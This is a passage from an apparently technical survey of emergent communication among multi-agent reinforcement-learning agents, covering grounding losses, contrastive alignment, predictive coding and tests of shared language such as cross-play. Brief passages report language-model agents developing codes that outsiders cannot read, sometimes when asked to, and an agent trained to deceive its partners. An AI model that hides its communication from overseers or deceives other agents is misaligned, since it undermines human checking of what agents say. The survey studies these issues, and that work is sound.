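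Newcomers could often learn these codes from seeing them used. After the first 14 rounds, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced the agent that saw the symptoms with one that had read up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. The more rounds it had read, the better it did, and it sometimes used characters to ask what a symbol meant. Results varied widely. With one GPT 5.4 code, the success rate rose from 85% with the original partner to 97% with the newcomer, while with one Opus 4.7 code it fell from 94% to 55%.

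Brevity was enough to make the messages in this experiment unreadable to outsiders, though nobody wanted them to be secret. Reward training that penalizes length would apply the same pressure toward brevity. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models can also develop codes that outsiders can't read when asked to do so.

Designers can test directly whether agents still share the meanings of their terms. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) shows agents the same events, certifies the terms they apply in the same way, and restricts their reasoning to those terms. Repeating the test detects later drift in meaning. The method reduced disagreement among fine-tuned language models by 51%. The test only establishes that the agents agree with each other, so a person who wants to read the messages has to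 take it too.

### What a human language costs

The first drawback is the need for data. LangGround's drop from 0.78 to 0.19 came when examples covered only part of the task. A rule-based oracle covers the whole task, but someone has to write it, and Toquebiau and colleagues adapted theirs to each task. The examples have one advantage over labels taken from the global state, because describing an agent's own observation doesn't require knowing what the other agents see.

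The vocabulary may also fit the task badly. Compass words give only a rough location, so a team that needs exact distances would have to send them some other way. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) objects more broadly that converting a model's internal state into sentences loses information and lets misunderstandings build up over many exchanges. This objection is somewhat persuasive for agents that run on the same model and can exchange internal states, but less so for separately owned agents, whose internal states may have nothing in common. Exchanging internal states also doesn't help a person who has to check what the agents are telling each other.

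Message length depends on how much of the human language the agents use. LAMARL's messages were shorter than its competitors' because its language had only a few phrases, while full English sentences were too long for the tight limit in *GlossoGen*. A designer can therefore keep messages short and readable to people, but only by deciding in advance what the agents will need to talk about.

Finally, all the owners depend on the same collection of descriptions. Using it lets them train their agents separately, without sharing weights or gradients, but someone has to maintain it and the owners have to adopt the same version. Any mistake in it spreads to every agent. If the descriptions swapped east and west throughout, the agents would still understand each other and earn full reward, but people reading their messages would go the wrong way.

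## Grounding messages without shared weights, gradients or labels

Two companies whose delivery robots use the same pavements could both benefit if the robots shared what they see. The companies are unlikely to exchange weights, connect their training runs or pay someone to label every message. But each company can train its own robots with an added loss calculated from what those robots observe and the messages they receive. The robots can also keep learning this way after deployment, without a simulator to supply answers.

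Lin and colleagues, like Lo and Sengupta, argue that human language arose without a central coordinator. But people were never as separate as independent learners. Their shared biology gives them much the same eyes, voices and habits of attention, a little like agents with the same network design. They also correct each other, as when a parent supplies a label by saying "no, that's a cat." Human language therefore had rough versions of two of the three remedies, shared parameters and supervised messages.

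Lin and colleagues take a more useful idea from nature, the hypothesis that communication began with sounds that got their meaning from the physical environment, and that other creatures then learned to interpret them. For artificial agents, this means giving the speaker a reason to describe what it sees before any listener understands it, so that its messages are worth learning to interpret.

### Losses for speaking and listening

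Eccles and colleagues still used reward to train messages, but added a loss for the speaker and another for the listener. They wanted to get agents out of the equilibrium in which the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them.

A speaker is informative if its messages vary overall but are fairly predictable given what it has seen. Entropy, written $H$, measures randomness, so the information in a message $m$ about the speaker's history $x$ is $H(m) - H(m \mid x)$. Maximising this directly gave poor results. The best policies are deterministic, and there the gradient of the entropy is infinite. It is also hard to move between nearly deterministic codes. To change its symbol for a red door from A to B, a speaker that uses only those two has to pass through an even mixture, whose entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Eccles and colleagues therefore gave the second entropy a target:

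$$L_{\text{speak}} = -\lambda H(m) + \mathbb{E}\big[(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}})^2\big]$$

The target entropy is usually about half the maximum, or 0.80 with five symbols. This leaves the speaker enough randomness to change its code.

The listener's loss compares its action probabilities with a prediction $\bar\pi$ made from the same history without the messages, $x'$:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \bar\pi(a \mid x')\big|$$

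Suppose a listener turns left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, turns right otherwise, and hears both messages equally often. Without the message, the predicted probability of each direction is 0.5, so the loss is $-0.8$ after either message. A listener that ignores messages has a loss of 0. Each agent can calculate its loss from its own network and experience.

Eccles and colleagues tested the losses on two tasks, with 50 runs for each setting. In the first, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to add that digit to its own. In the second, one agent can find treasure at the end of a tunnel but can't reach it, while its partner can reach it but has to search four tunnels. In the table, a run is successful if its reward exceeded what agents achieved without communicating.

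| Added losses | Successful runs, digits | Successful runs, treasure | Average reward, treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.5 |
| Speaking | 98% | 84% | 14.2 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.9 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.1 |

In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each agent could gain by responding perfectly to its partner's current behaviour. The speaking loss initially raised the listener's possible gain, and the listening loss initially raised the speaker's, so each loss helps the other agent start learning. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener didn't help in either task. They note that the most influential messages may not depend on what the speaker sees.

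Neither loss favours information that matters to the task. In a typical treasure team, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. The collector understood this report, since it reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101 when the researchers replaced all messages with the tunnel's symbol. But the team had settled on a code that didn't tell the collector which of the other three tunnels to search. The losses don't favour a common language either, since two speakers can both be informative while using different codes.

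### Sending a compressed observation

Lin and colleagues stopped training the speaker's messages on reward and had it compress its own observation instead. Each agent works as follows:

1. A network turns the agent's view $o$ into 128 numbers, $\phi(o)$.
2. An encoder compresses these into a message of ten bits.
3. The speaker's own decoder tries to recover the 128 numbers from the message, and training reduces the error $\lVert \phi(o) - \hat\phi(o) \rVert^2$.
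4. The other agents receive the message one step later and learn from reward how to act on it.

An encoder and decoder trained this way form an autoencoder. The ten bits require a straight-through estimator only inside the speaker. The channel can be discrete because no gradient crosses it.

Lin and colleagues used three tasks. In RedBlueDoors, two agents earn 1 if they open the red door before the blue one and 0 if they open the blue door first. In an image game, each agent has to name which of ten classes its partner's photograph belongs to, without seeing the photograph. In FindGoal, three agents search a grid for a goal. The table gives averages over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

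| Messages | RedBlueDoors, reward | Image game, reward | FindGoal, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 ± 0.096 | 0.082 ± 0.009 | 169.0 ± 26.8 |
| Trained by reward | 0.174 ± 0.009 | 0.099 ± 0.013 | 184.8 ± 25.2 |
| Trained by reward, with speaking and listening losses | 0.729 ± 0.072 | 0.142 ± 0.019 | 158.0 ± 12.3 |
| Autoencoder | 0.984 ± 0.002 | 0.348 ± 0.041 | 103.5 ± 20.2 |
| Full hidden state, as real numbers | 0.912 ± 0.046 | 0.346 ± 0.070 | 111.1 ± 26.1 |

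Adding the channel raised the reward by 0.807, which means that the messages accounted for most of the gain. The autoencoder could also have helped by improving the agents' vision, since one agent could in principle open both doors alone. Ten-bit messages did at least as well as the full hidden state of the sender's policy network, which Lin and colleagues had included as an upper bound.

The agents did much worse in the image game, with a reward of 0.348 out of a possible 1. A likely reason is that a photograph's class is only a small part of what distinguishes it from other photographs. A message that helps reconstruct the whole image may use most of its bits on the background.

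Autoencoding grounds the messages but gives the agents no reason to use the same code, because each speaker has a private decoder.

### Matching messages from the same moment

Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, try to supply the missing agreement. Their method, CACL (communication alignment contrastive learning), treats messages sent at about the same time as partial views of one situation and trains agents to make them similar. Each agent does the following:

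1. It stores the messages it sent and received over many episodes.
2. For each message $m$ of its own, it collects a set $P$ of matches, which are all the other messages that any agent sent within a few steps of $m$ in the same episode.
3. It compares these matches with the set $K$ of all other stored messages, including those from other episodes.
4. It adjusts its message network to reduce

$$L(m) = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{\exp(m \cdot p/\eta)}{\sum_{k \in K}\exp(m \cdot k/\eta)}.$$

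The agent first scales every message to length 1, so $m \cdot p$ is 1 when the two messages point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant $\eta$ is 0.1. Reward trains the policy but not the part of the network that produces messages.

This favours a common language. For example, two agents might both see a red door in one episode and a blue door in another, and each can send $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. If they use opposite codes, agent 1's message for red differs from agent 2's message for red and equals agent 2's message for blue, so the loss for each message is about 10. If they use the same code, the loss is about 0.0001. An autoencoder would have no error in either case.

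If all the matches came from the same instant, the loss would mostly reward messages about what several agents can see at once, which is what a listener least needs to hear. Matches from neighbouring steps include the speaker's own messages, so the loss also rewards describing a fact that only one agent sees, if it lasts for a few steps. This may be why CACL did poorly when Lo and colleagues removed the time window. In the earlier 2022 version, Lo and Sengupta treated all the messages in an episode as matches and found that the resulting messages formed cleaner clusters than the autoencoder's.

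### What CACL achieved

The main test was a hard version of Predator-Prey, in which four agents that cannot see one another must surround each of two prey on all sides. Lo and colleagues compared CACL with the autoencoder, DIAL, a version of the listening loss, and agents without a channel. Each agent had its own network, and those that communicated sent messages of four real numbers between 0 and 1. The table also gives protocol symmetry, the average similarity of the messages that different agents send for the same observations. The last column gives results for a separate classifier that used the agents' messages in Find-Goal to predict which of five regions held the goal.

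| Method | Both prey caught | Symmetry, Predator-Prey | Symmetry, Find-Goal | Symmetry, traffic junction | Goal region identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 48.3% ± 6.8 | – | – | – | – |
| DIAL | 33.3% ± 7.9 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 68.2% ± 1.8 |
| Listening loss | 50.0% ± 8.6 | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 78.3% ± 2.4 |
| Autoencoder | 51.7% ± 7.6 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 76.1% ± 3.4 |
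| CACL | 66.7% ± 7.9 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.002 | 91.3% ± 1.7 |

In six training runs with ten test episodes each, agents trained with CACL caught both prey in 40 of 60 episodes, against 31 with the autoencoder and 29 without a channel. With so few runs and episodes, CACL's lead could partly be luck. Its agents caught nothing in 33% of episodes, only slightly below the 37% for agents without a channel. CACL also had the shortest episodes in Find-Goal, where each agent saw only a three-by-three area and messages mattered most. At the traffic junction its lead was small, since agents did well there without messages.

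Even unrelated messages get a positive symmetry score, because every number in a message lies between 0 and 1. Two agents sending unrelated strings of four zeros and ones would score about 0.5 on average, roughly what DIAL scored in Find-Goal. If the numbers stay near the middle of the range, the score approaches 1 whatever the messages mean. The autoencoder's high scores therefore don't prove that its agents shared a code, and CACL's may also be somewhat inflated.

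The goal-region test is better evidence that CACL's messages are informative, since guessing would be right only 20% of the time. With a simpler classifier, CACL still scored 79.2%, against 53.7% for the next best method. But the simpler classifier was less accurate at detecting whether the speaker could see the goal, scoring 87.7% with CACL's messages and 94% to 97% with those of the other methods. This is probably because the loss pulls the message of an agent that sees the goal towards those of teammates that don't.

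Lo and colleagues also tested cross-play, forming teams of agents from separate training runs of the same method. They scored Predator-Prey by reward, where higher is better, and Find-Goal by the number of steps taken, with a limit of 512.

| Method | Predator-Prey, reward | Find-Goal, steps |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | −22.9 ± 2.0 | 476 ± 16 |
| Listening loss | −27.1 ± 2.9 | 492 ± 6 |
| Autoencoder | −37.9 ± 7.2 | 480 ± 15 |
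| CACL | −17.2 ± 5.1 | 469 ± 15 |

CACL did best in both tasks, but all these teams performed badly, and the Find-Goal differences are within the spread. Results from teams that mixed methods were no clearer. CACL agents scored between −24.6 and −28.8 in Predator-Prey when paired with agents trained by other methods. The best Find-Goal score, 440 ± 23, came from teams that combined autoencoder agents with listening-loss agents, even though these had no reason to share a code. Differences in search ability may therefore affect these scores more than differences in language.

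We should expect poor cross-play from CACL's loss. Matching messages gives a team a common language, but the loss stays the same if every agent in the team swaps $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so separate teams can settle on opposite codes.

### Why DIAL did worse than silence

Lo and colleagues gave each agent its own network, which may explain why DIAL's result differs from its success on the four-prisoner riddle in 2016. DIAL's best version then shared one network among the agents, and Foerster and colleagues found this sharing crucial in the digit games. The test by Lo and colleagues therefore shows what gradients between agents can do without shared weights.

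The task was also much longer, with up to 200 steps instead of ten, and the agents learned by an actor-critic method instead of Q-learning. Each speaker received gradients from three listeners whose separate networks were all changing. Lo and colleagues describe this kind of training as complex, noisy and hard to stabilise. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because they chose the size of the message-reading network to suit DIAL.

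### Adding reward to the messages

Lin and colleagues tried to use reward to improve a code that already carried information. They trained another network, on top of the autoencoder, to choose messages by reward. Performance fell in RedBlueDoors and the image game and stayed about the same in FindGoal. Training for up to a million iterations didn't help, and neither did alternating between the two objectives.

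Lo and colleagues passed DIAL's gradients into the message networks of both CACL and the autoencoder. The results were again generally worse, except in Find-Goal, where they were similar. Training the messages on reward thus generally hurt performance, whether through trial and error or through gradients between agents.

Both groups suspect that the two objectives conflict when they train the same network. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a similar concern about training a policy and messages in one network. Another possible cause is that training on reward keeps changing the code while the listener is still learning it. None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations, and there may be a better way to combine the objectives.

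### Collective predictive coding

The methods so far still assume that the agents have a common interest in the task. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption too. Their framework, MARL-CPC, builds on collective predictive coding, which treats a group's messages as a joint summary of the situation behind all its members' observations. Agent $i$ maximises

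$$J_i = \log P_i(x_i \mid m_1,\dots,m_N) - D_{KL}\big(Q_i(m_i \mid x_i)\,\Vert\,P(m_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is its observation and $m_i$ its message. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent draws a message from $Q_i$, its rule for speaking, and broadcasts it.
2. It tries to reconstruct its own observation from everyone's messages, including its own.
3. It passes the resulting gradient back through its own message only, and treats the others' messages as fixed numbers.
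4. It learns to act from its own reward, without letting that gradient reach the part that writes messages.

The sum of these objectives is a lower bound on the log-probability of all the observations, so each agent can work on its own part of a joint model. If the designer removes the second term and lets each decoder read only its own agent's message, the method becomes the autoencoder of Lin and colleagues. Reading everyone's messages can save space, because agent 2 gains little by describing a red door that agent 1 has already reported.

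The second term penalises messages that depart from a fixed distribution $P$. Yoshida and Taniguchi made all symbols equally likely under $P$, so this term pushes messages towards randomness, much like the exploration bonus that Eccles and colleagues warned about.

In one test, only one of two agents sees whether the right answer is left or right. Each earns 1 for its own correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one, so the informed agent gains nothing by sharing. Without communication, the other agent has to guess, and the pair can expect to earn $1 + 0.45 = 1.45$. Agents that learned messages by reward did no better than silent ones, while MARL-CPC came close to the maximum of 2. Its reward dropped significantly when its messages were replaced with random or empty ones. When Yoshida and Taniguchi changed the rules so that both agents had to be right to earn anything, learning messages by reward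 also worked, but it took longer than MARL-CPC and reached a lower final reward.

The speaker helps because its loss trains it to describe what it sees, whether or not it gains by doing so. Yoshida and Taniguchi justify this by pointing to altruism in human communication. But when different companies own the agents, it assumes that every owner will train its agents this way. An owner could instead remove the loss, or train its agents to deceive the others, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested newcomer learned to do.

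### Messages with a memory

A message based only on the current view is of little use if the important event happened three steps ago. *Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) therefore bases messages on each agent's world model, a network that remembers past observations and predicts what comes next. The loss combines the errors in predicting observations and rewards with terms that keep the model's internal state and messages predictable. Gradients still stop at messages from other agents.

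In both test tasks, one agent sees but can't act and gets no reward, and the other acts. In Observer, the first agent sees which of 16 cells hides a reward. In CatchApple, the first agent watches an object fall, with one row hidden from view, and the second agent has to reach the right column in time. The table gives the average return of the middle half of ten runs.

| Method | Observer | CatchApple |
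|---|---|---|
| World model, no channel | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| MARL-CPC, one of 20 symbols | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| MARL-CPC, four symbols from five | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Dreamer-CPC, one of 20 symbols | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Dreamer-CPC, four symbols from five | 39.9 | 28.5 |
| World model, observations shared | 53.6 | 38.2 |

Memory can't explain the whole gain, because in Observer the current view already shows where the reward is. World models may simply learn such tasks faster. Observer doesn't need the larger vocabulary either, since 20 symbols are enough for 16 cells, yet the score doubled with four shorter symbols. Takayama and colleagues didn't examine what the messages meant. Because only one agent is informed, the tasks also can't show whether speakers come to use the same code.

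Dreamer-CPC also requires coordination during training, even though it blocks gradients between agents. Its agents learn to act partly in imagined episodes, exchanging messages at each imagined step. Separate owners would have to keep their training computers connected and synchronised. By Amato's standard, this training is partly centralised.

### Agents with different eyes

All these experiments gave every agent the same kind of network. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* tests how much that matters, using two agents with different, frozen vision networks. They have no task and no reward. Both look at the same photograph, cropped or flipped differently, and describe it with five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. A round goes as follows:

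1. The speaker proposes a caption $c^*$, and the listener writes its own caption $c$.
2. The listener accepts the proposal with probability $\min\big(1,\, p(v \mid c^*)/p(v \mid c)\big)$, where $v$ is its own view of the photograph.
3. The listener trains on whichever caption it kept, and the agents later swap roles.

For example, if the proposed caption fits the listener's view half as well as the listener's own caption, the listener accepts it half the time. The table shows the results for increasingly different vision networks. The middle columns cover a test in which an agent matched images with the other agent's captions, choosing from ten options.

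| Vision networks | Similarity of the two | Right caption for an image | Right image for a caption | Captions in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 92.3% | 75.5% | 78 |
| Related | 0.42 | 87.6% | 62.0% | 47 |
| Very different | 0.07 | 59.0% | 35.5% | 11 |

With related networks, the agents lost some vocabulary but still understood each other well. When the networks were very different, the agents shared few captions, and each caption covered a wide range of images. The language also suited one agent better than the other. The first agent matched images with the second's captions 70.3% of the time, but the second did so with the first's only 47.7% of the time. These figures come from three runs per pair.

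The listener's check was essential. In the pair with related networks, agents that accepted every proposal agreed closely but ended up with 3.5 different captions on average, compared with 91 under the normal rule. Agents that accepted proposals at random, at the normal rate, did no better than chance at finding the right image for a caption.

This experiment relaxes the assumption that agents have identical vision more than the assumption that they share a design. The agents still have the same text network, vocabulary and losses. They also learn by looking at the same picture, which robots in different aisles can rarely do.

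### What the agents still have in common

None of these methods removes every form of coordination. The table lists what each relies on besides a channel and a message format.

| Method | What the agents have in common | Favours one code |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking and listening losses | A common reward | No |
| Autoencoder | Network design and loss, at least in the tests | No |
| CACL | The contrastive loss, real-valued messages, and a record of which messages belong together | Yes, within a team |
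| MARL-CPC | The loss, and messages from everyone at each step | No |
| Dreamer-CPC | The same, plus messages during imagined episodes | No |
| Captioning game | The same image, vocabulary, text network and losses | Yes |

A published technical standard could cover most of these requirements for separately owned agents. Lin and colleagues list identical designs as a limitation, but the autoencoder may not need them, since each listener learns to interpret each speaker. CACL requires more because its loss compares the agents' messages directly, which only makes sense if the messages have the same format and it is useful for them to have similar meanings.

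A simpler standard is a shared rule for turning observations into messages. In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang and colleagues fix this rule before training and give it to every robot. In some versions, the rule is an image encoder already trained on unlabelled images. The robots have a common language from the start, and each owner can keep its policy private. This requires sharing weights, but only once and only for producing messages. The drawback is that the language can't adapt to the task.

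### Saying everything and choosing nothing

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents indiscriminately report what they see. This could matter in FindGoal, where the grid has 25 obstacles on 225 cells, so a seven-by-seven view usually contains about five. Specifying their positions takes about 21 bits, but the message holds only ten. The encoder has to leave something out, and the reconstruction loss doesn't prioritize the goal.

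The agents still did well in FindGoal, probably because each agent uses the same image network for speaking and acting, so its own reward trains that network to detect the goal. This works when the speaker and listener need the same information. A robot that never uses the lift would not learn from its own reward to detect a broken lift, even if its teammates are waiting to use it.

Takayama and colleagues' tasks avoid the problem because the observing agent sees only the fact its partner needs. CACL partly remedies it by favouring facts that last for several steps or that several agents can detect. But a short-lived warning that only one agent can give meets neither condition, and it may be the most important message.

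## Testing whether the team has a common language

Agents can earn a high reward without sharing a language. In the four-state game, 552 of the 576 perfect two-way solutions use two different codes, and in an easy task the agents may not need messages at all. Establishing that they share a language takes several tests. It makes sense to test first whether the agents respond to each other's messages, because comparing their codes is of little use if they don't.

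### Does the channel help?

The first test compares the team with one trained from the start without a channel, keeping everything else the same, including any sharing of weights. If the team with the channel reliably gets more reward, its messages are having an effect, as Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Equal reward is less conclusive, since the silent team may have found a habit that works just as well, such as always passing on the right. A higher reward than a rival communication method doesn't prove a better language either, because the agents may just be better at acting.

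Training a single team and blanking its messages afterwards is quicker, but Lowe and colleagues warn that a network can fail just because its training included no blank messages. Blanking is most useful when the team's performance doesn't change, as Hill and colleagues found. Shuffling is a fairer test. The tester replaces each message with one that the same agent sent at the same step of another episode, so the listener gets familiar messages that no longer match what the speaker sees.

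The drop in score after shuffling measures how much the listener relies on messages, which can be more than the channel adds to the score. Suppose a listener choosing between two doors picks the right one 70% of the time on its own, and a speaker's message is right 90% of the time. The listener does best to follow the message and score 90%. With shuffled messages it scores 50%, a drop of 40 points, though the channel adds only 20 points to what the listener scores alone.

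### Do messages carry information, and does anyone act on it?

Lowe and colleagues split communication into two behaviours. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than an empty message would. Both definitions are loose enough that nearly any agent meets them slightly, so the degree is what matters. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds stricter versions.

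A common measure of signalling is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is zero if the two are statistically independent. A similar measure of listening, based on how often each message precedes each of the listener's actions, can fail to detect listening. Suppose the listener opens the door named in the message when its own light is green, and the other door when the light is red. If the light is green half the time, whatever the message, then each message precedes each door equally often, and the counts show no relation although the listener uses every message.

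A test can also overstate how much a listener uses the messages it receives. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. If speaker and listener both see the same obstacle, the messages will predict the listener's swerve even if the listener ignores them.

A better test intervenes. The tester holds the listener's observation $o$ fixed, feeds it each possible message in turn, and records how far its action probabilities move:

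$$I(o) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o, m)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\,\pi(a \mid o, m')}$$

The average of this quantity over observations is the causal influence of communication. It is 0 for a listener that ignores messages and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for the listener with the coloured light if both messages are equally common.

The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for listening. That claim is too strong when influence is measured only one step ahead, because a robot told that aisle 7 is blocked may drive straight on for twenty steps before it turns. In long tasks, the tester has to swap one message for another and compare whole episodes. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages to reduce the computation.

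### Messages that match actions but reach no one

The main experiment of Lowe and colleagues shows why both measurements are necessary. Two agents played a one-round game in which they exchanged messages and then each chose an action. Their actions determined their rewards according to a table, which both could see and which changed at random every round. The agents' interests only partly agreed, so they weren't a fully cooperative team.

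Lowe and colleagues trained agents with two actions and four messages, and the agents seemed to signal what they would do next. The mutual information between an agent's message and its next action was 0.20, compared with about 0.001 for random messages. But it was still 0.20 when the researchers trained new agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery, so that signalling could not help.

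The cause was the architecture, in which the same layers fed both the action output and the message output. To produce good actions, those layers had to separate situations by the action they called for, and the messages reflected that separation as a side effect. This happened even when Lowe and colleagues didn't train the message output at all (0.17). When they used separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.03.

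The listeners hardly reacted to the messages. Causal influence, as Lowe and colleagues compute it, has a minimum equal to the logarithm of the number of messages, here 1.386, and the average was 1.408. It was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of games, and in 99.9% of games with eight actions. Each agent could already predict roughly what the other would do from the reward table, so the message added almost nothing.

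They suspect that this can happen wherever actions and messages come from shared layers, which is common in cooperative teams too. It is sensible to repeat their control, which trains a second team on scrambled messages. If that team scores just as high on signalling, the first team's score is a by-product. If all the weights that connect incoming messages to the listener's first layer are zero, it can't be listening. Nonzero weights don't prove that it is listening, and in this experiment they were about as large as those for the reward table.

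### Is the code common?

*Protocol symmetry* measures whether agents would say the same thing in the same situation. Lo and colleagues feed one agent's observations to every other agent and compare the messages:

$$\text{symmetry} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\Psi^i(o_t^j)\cdot\Psi^j(o_t^j)}{\lVert\Psi^i(o_t^j)\rVert\,\lVert\Psi^j(o_t^j)\rVert}$$

Here $T$ is the set of time steps, $N$ is the number of agents, $o_t^j$ is what agent $j$ observes at time $t$, and $\Psi^i$ is agent $i$'s rule for turning observations into messages. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two messages. If two agents respond to the same observation with $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the top of the fraction is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. Both messages have length 1, so the bottom is 1 and the symmetry is 0.6.

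This is the formula behind the scores of 0.50 to 0.69 for DIAL and 0.92 to 0.98 for CACL. A high score can mislead in three ways:

- Agents that all send the same constant message score 1 and communicate nothing.
- Agents with shared weights and no agent index score 1 by construction, whether or not their code is any good. With an index, the tester should feed in the same observation under each index.
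- Messages that vary only slightly around a common value score close to 1 even if the codes conflict. Say one agent sends $(0.6, 0.5)$ for a red door and $(0.4, 0.5)$ for a blue one, and its partner does the reverse. Their codes are opposites, yet the symmetry is 0.98.

Subtracting each agent's average message before computing the symmetry exposes the last problem. The messages in the example become $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$, and the symmetry drops to −1. A constant message becomes a row of zeros, which leaves the formula undefined and is also a clear warning. For discrete symbols, the tester can count how often two agents choose the same one, but also needs a baseline. Two agents that each send A 90% of the time, regardless of what they see, will agree 82% of the time.

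Symmetry covers only how agents speak, but Peters and colleagues also count a language as asymmetric if an agent's words mean one thing when it sends them and another when it receives them. A tester can check for this by pairing an agent with a copy of itself. The two-agent teams of Graesser and colleagues failed this test.

Agents can also succeed with copies of themselves without having a common language. Each may understand both itself and its partner while the two use different words, like people who speak different languages but understand both. *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020) reports a similar result, in which agents communicated well after swapping roles even though the same word could refer to different things depending on who used it. The copy test should therefore be used together with the symmetry score. It adds nothing for a team with shared weights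 and no index, since those agents are already copies of each other.

### What do the messages mean?

One way to test for a common language is to group similar messages and check what the speakers were seeing. Lo and colleagues recorded messages from CACL agents in ten episodes of Find-Goal, reduced them to two dimensions, and ran a clustering algorithm. One cluster came from agents that could see the goal and another from agents that could see a teammate. Messages from different agents and episodes fell into the same clusters, which is some evidence of a common code. But a person has to label the clusters, and can easily find a pattern they expect.

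A probe is a small classifier that gives a numerical score. It is trained to predict a chosen fact from the messages alone, then tested on messages it hasn't seen. Each possible answer should appear equally often in the recorded situations. Otherwise, the probe can score well by always guessing the most common one.

The result depends on how powerful the probe is. In the goal-region test on Find-Goal, a two-layer probe did better on the autoencoder's messages than on DIAL's. A one-layer probe reversed the order, with 48% for the autoencoder and 52% for DIAL, though the margins of error overlapped. Lo and colleagues used two layers in their main test because their agents also read messages with two layers. Matching the probe to the agents is a good rule, since information that only a stronger network can extract is of little use to the listener.

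Even a well-matched probe may find information that no listener uses. The probe is trained on labels to extract one particular fact, but the listener is trained on reward and may never have needed that fact or may already have it. A probe therefore tests signalling but not listening. To test listening, the tester can send a message that the probe decodes as "goal at top left" when the goal is elsewhere, and see whether the listener heads towards the top left.

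If a probe trained on one agent's messages also works on another's, the two agents probably use the same code. If the probe does worse than chance, they may well use the same symbols with swapped meanings.

### Does the code survive use?

A code can pass every test so far and still fail on the real channel. The first check is to run the team with discrete messages, which can remove information that the agents had encoded in decimal places. The next is to add errors at increasing rates. If each bit has a 5% chance of flipping, a four-bit message arrives intact 81% of the time and a ten-bit message only 60%, so a longer code needs some redundancy to be useful.

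Message delay needs a separate test, and published results on it are scarce. Its effect depends on what the messages describe. A report of a blocked aisle stays accurate for minutes, but if a car moves one cell per step, a report of its position that arrives three steps late is off by three cells. Delay can also break a code that relies on timing, such as one where the same symbol has different meanings at steps 2 and 3.

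The baseline in each case is the score of the team trained without a channel. If errors or delay push a team's score below that baseline, the messages are doing more harm than good.

### Does it work with strangers?

The hardest test is cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. For two runs with joint policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula:

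$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward and the superscript marks the agent's role, so each run supplies the first agent once and the second agent once. A team's ordinary score is called its self-play score. The gap between this and its cross-play score shows how much the team relies on conventions specific to one run.

That gap is very large when many codes work equally well. Suppose every run of the $N$-state game finds a perfect code, and each of the $N!$ codes is equally likely. If we pair a speaker from one run with a listener from another, the listener's answers are a random rearrangement of the states, which leaves one state in place on average, whatever $N$ is. Such pairs therefore succeed $1/N$ of the time on average, no better than guessing. With four states, one pairing in 24 works perfectly and nine in 24 never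 succeed.

In real tasks, agents from separate runs can also fail to cooperate because they have learned different habits of movement. To isolate the effect of language, the tester can show both teams the same observations, build a dictionary between their messages, and repeat the test with translated messages. If the score recovers, the teams failed only because their codes differed.

Wolski and colleagues advise using many runs, because cross-play scores tend to fall into separate groups with few scores in between. They also count each run in only one pair when they estimate the margin of error, since pairs that share a run aren't independent.

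*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of unfamiliar partner: those from other runs of the same method, those trained by other methods, and people or models of people. Agents from two companies that follow one published method fall somewhere between the first two kinds, since the companies' programmers will fill in details differently. Wolski and colleagues tested this case with eleven versions of one method in a cooperative game called Yokai. Partners from different versions scored 4.85 on average, and partners from different runs of one version scored 4.89. For that method and game, at least, cross-play between runs is a fair substitute for cross-play between versions.

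### Other-Play

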